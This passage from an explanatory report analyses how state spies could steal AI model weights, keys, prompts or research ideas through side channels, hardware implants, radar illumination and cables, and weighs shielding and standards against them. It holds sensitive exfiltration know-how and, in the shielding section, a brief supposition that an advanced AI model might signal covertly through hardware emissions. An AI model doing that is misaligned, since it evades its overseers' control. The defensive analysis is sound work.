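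With a stolen attestation key, a spy also might not need access to the target's servers. The spy could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use that key to pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one. If the company's key server accepts any genuine chip and the spy can connect to it, it may send the spy the key to the weights. The spy could then use that key to decrypt the weights on a stolen drive.

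The remedy is to accept only chips that the company knows it owns. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that a company sign a certificate for the unique number of each of its processors, and Intel offers something similar for its own processors. Checking the certificate adds only a few milliseconds. A spy would then have to tamper with one of the company's own machines, which the proposal relies on physical security to prevent.

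### Reading one conversation

Someone who steals a prompt may learn a customer's legal problem, or a plan that a researcher at the AI company has discussed with the model. The SL5 standard also counts model outputs as critical assets because a competitor could train an imitation on them, though that takes far more text. A channel of 1,000 bits per second carries about 11 megabytes a day, or 1.8 million words. This is plenty for reading particular conversations, but only about a hundred-thousandth of the estimated terabyte of text that OpenAI's models produce in a day.

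A spy may also be able to infer text from a processor's emissions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, from October 2026, tested this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, running the Llama model with one billion weights. The team held a probe against the underside of the circuit board, directly below the processor.

To choose each token, the model multiplies a list of 2,048 numbers, which summarizes the text so far, by a table of its whole vocabulary. The radio signal from this calculation depends on the list, and so on the word that comes next. The team recorded the model producing 50 words, mostly about health, and trained a neural network to recognize them:

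| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the word from a list of the 50 words | 97.2% correct |
| Identify the same words from all 128,256 tokens | 94.3% correct |
| Identify words that were not in the training data | In the top 100 guesses 67% of the time, never in the top five |
| Recover the key word of the prompt | 88.7% correct |

Each guess needed only one recording, while the attacks on weights needed thousands or millions. The spy does the repetitive work beforehand on another device of the same type. With 250 training recordings per word, the system was already right 89% of the time.

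The prompt result is weaker than it sounds because every test prompt told the model to say "hello" and then the key word. Only that word varied, and the model was about to produce it. The second row has a similar problem, since the network had trained only on those 50 words. The third row is the relevant one for a spy who wants to read ordinary conversations, and there the system could usually guess the general subject but not the word.

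The conditions also favored the attack. The processor ran at a fixed speed, and an electrical signal from the board marked the start of each calculation, though the team thinks software could find the start without that signal. The training and test recordings came from the same collection.

The team did not test a GPU, but expects a GPU's higher speed and parallel calculations to make the attack harder. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that most, if not all, physical attacks on language models so far have involved ordinary single-chip systems. The same text appears on the user's screen, which is probably an easier target than a GPU that handles many customers' prompts at once.

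### Adapters are valuable only with the right model

The small sets of extra weights that companies train to customize a model are known as *adapters*. In the most common method, the adapted version of a matrix W is

W + B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The adapter therefore stores r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an r of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An adapter for a model with 192 such matrices has about 25 million numbers, or about 50 megabytes at 16 bits each.

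At 5,000 bits per second, such an adapter takes 22 hours to send, or at least 32 hours with error correction on a channel as noisy as Guri's. A thief can easily wait that long. But adapters for larger models can take up gigabytes, and each gigabyte takes 18.5 days to send before error correction.

A stolen adapter is useless without the original model. If that model is public, the thief can get it and run the company's product, so adapter theft is a bigger worry for companies that build on public models than for developers of secret ones.

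### Research ideas

The most valuable small secrets may be ideas for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls these *algorithmic insights*, meaning new techniques and know-how that substantially improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a year of new ideas helps almost as much as tripling the number of chips.

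An important idea may fit in a few paragraphs, and a thief doesn't need every word, because a knowledgeable reader can fill in gaps, as with the typewriter text in Moscow. The thief still might not gain that much, because some ideas work only with particular data or hardware, and a short description may leave out essential details.

Ideas are also harder to secure than weights. They are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that ideas can leak through conversations or a visible screen. An egress limit around the weights doesn't prevent these leaks, because most copies of the ideas are outside it.

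### Offices are closer to the old targets

The historical operations mostly targeted people who typed, read and talked in ordinary rooms, as AI researchers do. A researcher types no faster than an embassy secretary, so a keyboard implant would need only about 20 bits per second, as the Gunman bug did. A room microphone would pick up a research meeting as well as earlier ones picked up an ambassador's conversation.

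Screens also suit a spy much better than GPUs do, because they repeat the same picture. A page of text that stays up for ten seconds gives the spy about 600 frames to average, 50 times as many as Kuhn needed to read a laptop through three walls. But that laptop is old, so the result may not hold for current screens.

Getting close may be easier too. An office in a city has neighbors, visitors and cleaners, and a spy may be able to rent the rooms next door. The company also buys its keyboards and monitors through ordinary channels, much as the State Department shipped its typewriters with the furniture.

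Under the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, an office in San Francisco with access to the protected network must meet the same physical requirements as the data center, including radio shielding and a ban on wireless devices. It can have windows only where safety codes require them. But the exact requirements depend on whether the company wants to protect only weights and keys or also its research ideas.

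Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include shielding against emanations only at the top two of their five security levels for ideas, and they warn that those levels would probably change how a company works. They also say a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its ideas. Its offices would then have no shielding, even if its data center did.

Shielding is probably not the first priority for most companies. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human spying and careless staff highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level. For example, a spy might get a researcher to explain an idea at a conference, and then wouldn't need to capture it from a screen.

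## Which conditions could a state attacker meet at a guarded GPU campus?

A GPU campus has two advantages over an embassy. It often has far more land around it, and if it is in its owner's home country, the local police and customs officers are not working for the spy. Its main disadvantage is its size. The US embassy in Moscow needed 250 typewriters, while a large campus has tens of thousands of servers, and technicians open or replace some of them every day.

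The most detailed public rules for a guarded GPU campus are in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The standard divides a facility into Red Zones, where protected information may be present, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. Red Zones are modeled on the SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), the type of room where the US government handles its most sensitive secrets. The draft is version 0.1, and nobody has to follow it. It is meant to let AI companies reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

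### A distant fence and nearby contractors

The site Meta announced in 2024 for its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, covered 2,250 acres, or about 9 square kilometers. If the site were square, a building in the middle would be about 1.5 kilometers from the fence. A signal at that distance is about 36 dB weaker than at the 80 feet from which the Bell engineers read a cipher machine. Reading weights from a GPU's emissions already looked hopeless at 100 meters, so on a site like this, distance alone protects the weights from a spy who only listens from outside the fence.

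Other sites have much less space. xAI put its first Colossus supercomputer in a former appliance factory in Memphis. Many companies rent part of a shared data center, where a spy could become a customer and legally install equipment on the other side of a wall. RAND's Security Level 4, one step below SL5, calls for the machines that store the weights to have at least their own room, away from thin shared walls and out of sight of any window.

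Contractors are a bigger problem than neighbors. A campus needs electricians, cooling engineers, cleaners and delivery drivers, and builders may still be working on one hall while another is running. RAND points out that a contractor's job doesn't have to involve the sensitive system, as long as it gives access to the right room. RAND also cites a report that the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program used several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant.

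The contractor doesn't have to stay, either. Someone could leave a small receiver inside a generator housing or on a roof, or land one on a roof with a drone. As long as nobody found it, the receiver could send its data out over the mobile phone network.

The defense is to control who and what gets near the machines. Guards, locks and visitor logs are already common, and RAND assumes standard cloud providers have them. RAND's stricter measures include regular sweeps for unauthorized devices (Level 3), a ban on phones and laptops near the weights (Level 4), and supervision of everyone (Level 5). Thiergart and colleagues want at least two people with the highest clearance in a Red Zone at all times, and an escort for anyone without that clearance. AI companies disclose little about which of these measures they use.

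A large site is also harder to guard. The SL5 draft adopts the SCIF rule that someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible outside a locked container, as it presumably is on a running server. A guard driving at 40 kilometers per hour needs four and a half minutes just to cross a 3-kilometer site.

### Too many machines to take apart

Hardware implants are a more serious threat. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, warns that states target servers, AI chips and network equipment to install backdoors. It says the rush for AI hardware has created a high-volume, concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) adds that buyers have little leverage because few companies sell the key components.

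Hardware also keeps arriving after the campus opens. Guo and Tomlinson write that in the largest AI data centers, components fail daily and sometimes hourly. Each repair brings in a replacement part and a person who handles the machine. The NSA could protect one shipment of embassy equipment with special bags and marked staples, but a campus would need similar care for deliveries that continue as long as it operates.

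Power and cooling equipment needs checking too, because an implant in a power supply could signal over the cable it is already connected to, and few people would think to look there. Attackers have used such equipment before, though through software. RAND cites the theft of 110 million customers' data from the retailer Target, whose network the attackers entered through the heating and air-conditioning system.

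For SL5, RAND recommends inspecting every device in the isolated network frequently, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks hold four GPUs per server tray, so a campus with 100,000 GPUs in such racks would have 25,000 trays. If an inspector needs half an hour per tray, a weekly check takes 12,500 hours, which is full-time work for more than 300 inspectors. Every inspection also gives someone a chance to tamper with the machine.

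The alternative is to inspect a random sample. If the company checks a fraction f of its machines and k of them contain implants, the chance of checking at least one of those is

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share inspected | 1 implant | 10 implants | 100 implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% |

Sampling therefore works well against a spy who tampers with a whole shipment but badly against one who tampers with a single machine. The table also assumes that the inspector recognizes the implant, and the 1978 inspection in Moscow shows that this is optimistic.

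The company can improve its odds of finding an implant by choosing what to inspect. A tray of four GPUs may hold only part of a large model, so a spy who wants the whole file would do better with an implant in a storage server or in a machine that handles the keys. The campus has far fewer of these machines than GPU trays, and the company could realistically X-ray all of them.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for critical hardware to be physically inspected before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They also want companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, but those tests check that security features work, for example that the chip rejects unsigned code. A chip could pass all of them even if its board had an extra radio.

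Encryption helps with the implants that inspectors miss. The SL5 draft requires AI chips to encrypt everything they send to each other, so an implant on a cable would collect only ciphertext. An implant at the chip itself could still reach unencrypted data, so the draft also calls for tamper protection around the processor and its memory. Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial chips fall short of these requirements, and that companies have to ask for new features years before a chip goes into production.

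Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends that the US government track AI components from factory to data center, including shipping routes and handling, to find where someone could tamper with them. This would address the kind of interdiction the NSA used against Syria, but it is only a proposal.

### A beam has to get in and out

For illumination, the spy needs a transmitter within range and a reflector inside the building. The building obstructs the path between them, because data centers have few windows and contain long rows of metal cabinets.

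With nothing in the way, the NSA's old radar at 1 kilowatt would reach about 45 meters against a reflector that copies fast network traffic. Because the signal crosses the shielding on the way in and again on the way out, every 20 dB shortens the range tenfold. The slower signal in this table needs no more bandwidth than speech, which would be plenty for an encryption key:

| Shielding around the reflector | Range for 100-megabit network traffic | Range for a signal as narrow as speech |
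|---|---|---|
| None | 45 m | 630 m |
| 25 dB | 2.5 m | 36 m |
| 40 dB | 0.45 m | 6 m |

Even modest shielding would therefore force the spy to bring the transmitter onto the campus. The NSA planned to fit its newer radar into a slim briefcase, so this is conceivable, but the operator would have to get past the guards and stay close to the building.

The beam is also easy to detect. In open space, a simple antenna 1 kilometer from a 2-watt transmitter at 1.5 GHz receives about 2,800 times as much power as the thermal noise in a 45 MHz band, even if the transmitter isn't pointing toward it. A rural campus also has fewer legitimate transmitters nearby than an embassy in a capital, so an unexplained signal would stand out more.

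Defenders can still detect the beam only if they are monitoring while it is on. The SL5 draft does not specifically require receivers that monitor continuously for incoming beams. Adding them would be cheap, since the same receivers could also pick up hidden transmitters.

### Power, water and fiber

Power lines, telephone lines and metal cooling pipes can all carry a signal past a shield. An embassy has a few power and telephone lines, while a large AI campus may draw a gigawatt of power and has cooling pipes running through every hall.

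Suitable filters are on the market. Power Systems Design's *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, an article that promotes one manufacturer's products, describes TEMPEST filters from 16 amperes, for a single power inlet, to 4,800 amperes, for a building's main supply. If the larger figure is the current in each wire of a three-phase supply at 400 volts, one filter can handle

√3 × 400 × 4,800 ≈ 3.3 million watts

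A 1-gigawatt campus would need about 300 of them, or more if it has backup feeds. That is a lot of equipment, but not unusual for a site that already has hundreds of large transformers and generators.

How fast data could leave also depends on the filter's specification. According to the article, the filters let through the 50-hertz power and block signals most strongly from either 10,000 or 100,000 hertz upward, depending on the risk. Below that point, some of a spy's signal may get through. If that signal is as strong as the noise, 1 TB could leave over a single power feed in two and a half years with the 100,000-hertz filter, or in 25 years with the 10,000-hertz filter.

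Pipes need a different solution because they can't be fitted with electrical filters. Under a US military building specification on WBDG, a construction guidance website, metal conduits for electrical cables must have a nonmetallic section if they pass through a TEMPEST shield. The section must be at least 150 millimeters long and start within 50 millimeters of the shield. It stops current from continuing along the metal. A plastic section in a cooling pipe would also stop current in the pipe wall, but the water inside could still carry some of the signal.

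Optical fiber removes the problem for data lines because it carries light instead of an electrical current. According to the same specification, it can cross a shield without a filter. Fiber is also the fastest way for anyone who controls a computer at one end to send data out of the building, so companies also need egress limits.

Once a line leaves the building, a spy can also tap it, as the British did in STOCKADE. Guo and Tomlinson report that Microsoft now trains models across data centers in different places, connected by dedicated fiber. For traffic from the most sensitive systems, Thiergart and colleagues require hardened conduits with alarms even if the traffic is encrypted, whereas the normal SCIF rule applies only to unencrypted traffic. They also want two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one does not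 expose the data.

The network that administrators use to control the servers may be a more practical route than any of these cables and pipes. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the server remotely, even if its main operating system has failed. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who compromises these controllers can spread through a whole cluster. IAPS lists management networks as a separate way for weights to leave a data center. A spy who gets in this way needs no receiver nearby, just as the NSA needed none for its beacon in Syria.

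The remedy is to isolate the management network from the outside world, but isolation is hard to maintain. One expert told RAND that automated tests detect unintended internet communication on air-gapped classified networks about 300 times a year.

### How much shielding is enough?

The SL5 draft calls for radio shielding around every Red Zone. Inside the zone, the systems that run the most sensitive models must also be in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, an American specification for radio-shielded enclosures. The specification requires 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, so at most one ten-billionth of the power gets out. Thiergart and colleagues want the racks as a second layer of protection, and because an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

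They still list as an open question, though, whether racks need the full 100 dB or whether a weaker specification would do. The answer depends on what the company is trying to stop. Older US military guidance used about 50 dB where TEMPEST was the only concern.

For stray emissions from GPUs, 50 dB is already a lot, because it would turn one day of recording into about 270 years.

A deliberate transmitter is much harder to contain. Suppose a spy has hidden a 1-watt radio in a rack and has an antenna 100 meters away. In free space, a simple antenna receives this share of the transmitted power:

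(λ / 4πd)²

λ is the wavelength, 0.3 meters at 1 GHz, and d is the distance. At 100 meters the share is about 6 parts in 100 million. Heat produces noise of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts per hertz in the receiver. For a band of 20 MHz, the Shannon–Hartley formula then gives these limits:

| Shielding | Highest rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 390 million bits/s | 6 hours |
| 40 dB | 120 million bits/s | 18 hours |
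| 50 dB | 60 million bits/s | 1.5 days |
| 80 dB | 200,000 bits/s | 15 months |
| 100 dB | 2,000 bits/s | 120 years |

The first 50 dB make little difference, because the signal starts out far stronger than the noise. With 16 dB of extra antenna gain, the spy would need only 13 days at 80 dB and three years at 100 dB. A real receiver would do somewhat worse in every case.

Attenuation of 80 dB is too little on its own against a good hidden radio, but the attenuation of separate layers roughly adds up. An 80 dB rack in a building with 25 dB of shielding would do about as well as a 100 dB rack in an unshielded one. This suggests that Thiergart and colleagues could accept a weaker rack if the building is shielded well enough. No realistic amount of shielding protects a key from such a radio, because even at 2,000 bits per second it can send one in an eighth of a second, so the company has to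 find the implant to protect its keys.

In *Applying STPA*, a presentation on securing an AI data center against a state, Comer and Young (2026) found that they needed specialists' help to refine their general analysis accurately. Deciding how much shielding to use probably also requires specialists, because the right amount depends on the building and the distance to the fence.

Shielded racks are sold commercially. ETS-Lindgren (2026) sells one with power filters, wheels and up to 80 dB of attenuation. According to its brochure, the company also sells enclosures that meet NSA 94-106 and fit a standard 42-unit rack.

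Cooling a shielded rack is harder. Air can flow through a shield if the openings are narrow, deep metal tubes, because a radio wave can't travel through a tube much narrower than its wavelength. A round tube 1 centimeter wide blocks everything below about 17.6 GHz. At 10 GHz, a wave loses about 26 dB for every centimeter of tube, so a tube 4 centimeters deep weakens it by about 100 dB. But a current 72-GPU rack gives off around 120 kilowatts of heat, and liquid has to carry most of it away. The pipes for that liquid also have to cross the shield, and radio waves can get through a narrower opening when it is filled with water, because their wavelength is much shorter in water than in air. Water absorbs them strongly at high frequencies, though.

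The rating also applies only while the door is closed, and technicians have to open it for every repair. A worn seal or a badly installed cable can undo much of the shielding without anyone noticing, so somebody has to remeasure the shielding from time to time.

It isn't clear how many AI data centers have any of this. A door manufacturer told gb&d, a building trade magazine, that data centers had become a market for its radio-shielding doors, and the article mentions ratings of 25 to 40 dB. That shows some demand, but not that anyone has shielded a frontier AI campus.

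### When the campus is in another country

AI companies are also building data centers abroad, partly because electricity and suitable sites are scarce at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* treats this shortage as the background to the security debate.

The best-known project is in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 10-square-mile AI campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. It was to include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. G42's chairman at the time was also the UAE's national security adviser.

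There is no public evidence that the UAE intends to spy on the campus. But as a host it could meet conditions that a foreign spy in Louisiana would find much harder:

| What a spy needs | Foreign state at a US campus | Host state at a campus on its territory |
|---|---|---|
| A place near the machines | Rents property or recruits a contractor, and risks arrest | Controls land, building permits, work visas and police |
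| Access to equipment | Needs an agent at a factory, shipper or repair company | Can inspect or delay shipments at customs |
| A radio beam | Has to hide the transmitter from the local authorities | Can license a transmitter nearby as cover |
| A line out of the site | Has to tap it secretly | May own or regulate the power grid and telephone network |

A square of 10 square miles is about 5 kilometers across, so the Abu Dhabi campus has even more room than Meta's original site. The extra room helps much less against a host state, which could have people inside the fence from the start of construction.

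International law forbids a host country to enter an embassy without permission or to open its diplomatic bags, but a commercial data center has no such protection. Customs officers can open its crates, as Soviet officials probably did with the typewriters, and they don't have to do it secretly. The police can enter with a warrant. In an extreme case, a government can send in the army. RAND cites Myanmar, where soldiers broke into data centers across the country during the 2021 coup.

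An ally may still spy, as the French learned from STOCKADE. A third country may also find it easier to recruit contractors or bribe officials in Abu Dhabi than in Louisiana.

The company can reduce these risks by sealing its shipments and bringing its own staff for sensitive work. It can also keep its newest model at home, which is the most reliable protection but defeats much of the purpose of building a large campus abroad.

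### What the other rules cover

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. It found that the standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations unless the site handles classified information.

NIST's new draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, does not fill this gap. It covers the computers, networks and storage, but leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling systems to a separate effort. It describes supply chain and personnel threats, but leaves most of those issues to the same effort. Whether a spy can get close, install something or find a wire depends on these areas.

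RAND's 2024 report recommends protection against only the simplest TEMPEST attacks at Security Level 4 (SL4) and the equivalent of a SCIF at SL5. It said SL5 was not yet achievable. Nevo, the report's lead author, later wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a solution to part of that problem, an SL5 design for running finished models. The design splits the facility into strictly separate parts connected by *data diodes*, devices that let data through in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND says companies could build such a facility today with proven technology.

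The facility would be inconvenient to use, with limited connectivity, fixed software and very little physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design also protects only models that are already trained. A company training a new model needs thousands of GPUs, frequent repairs and constantly changing software, and it still has no equivalent design to follow.

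Self-certification is another weakness. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief decides whether its site meets the facility rules. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides enough assurance. A security chief whose company is racing its competitors may find it hard to close a campus over a leaky door seal.

### Does shielding deserve the money now?

One estimate puts the cost of a full set of defenses against leaks below 1% of the cost of a cluster. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs costs roughly $3 million to $4 million, so the enclosure and the rack's share of the filters and building work would cost at most $30,000 to $40,000, which is little compared with what the company has at stake.

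It is also much easier to do early. Thiergart and colleagues put facility construction first in their draft because companies can't add it at short notice. Someone who wants to shield a finished hall may have to shut it down, reroute its pipes and replace its doors. If the hardware has a useful life of five years, each month of shutdown wastes about 1.7% of it, which is more than the defenses would have cost. (Not everything has to wait for a new building. MIRI's survey is about defenses that someone can add to a finished data center.)

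The case against starting with shielding is that spies have easier options. A company would gain little from a shielded rack if its staff could copy the weights to a laptop. RAND notes that many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole set of weights through a side channel, though leaking keys is more feasible. It advises companies to get one security level working well before they spend heavily on the next, and TEMPEST protection appears only at the top two of its five levels. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Nevo likewise describes people as some of the most common ways in.

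This is convincing advice on what to fix first in an existing data center, but it is less convincing for a new one, because money is probably not the main constraint. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on a campus can afford both background checks and filters. Security specialists are harder to find, but metalwork and filters mostly need construction engineers, so this work only partly competes for the specialists who deal with insiders and hacking. RAND itself makes an exception for companies that need to reach a high security level within a few years, and suggests they start early on measures with long lead times.

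The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought Level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the first group is right, the shielding is a small waste. If the second group is right, shielding alone won't protect the weights, though it may still force a spy to use slower or more detectable methods.

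A company will probably replace its GPUs within several years and can wait until then to order shielded racks, as long as the hall has room for them. But the building will last for decades, so the company can't put off deciding where the walls go, how far they are from the fence, and whether the power rooms have space for 300 large filters.
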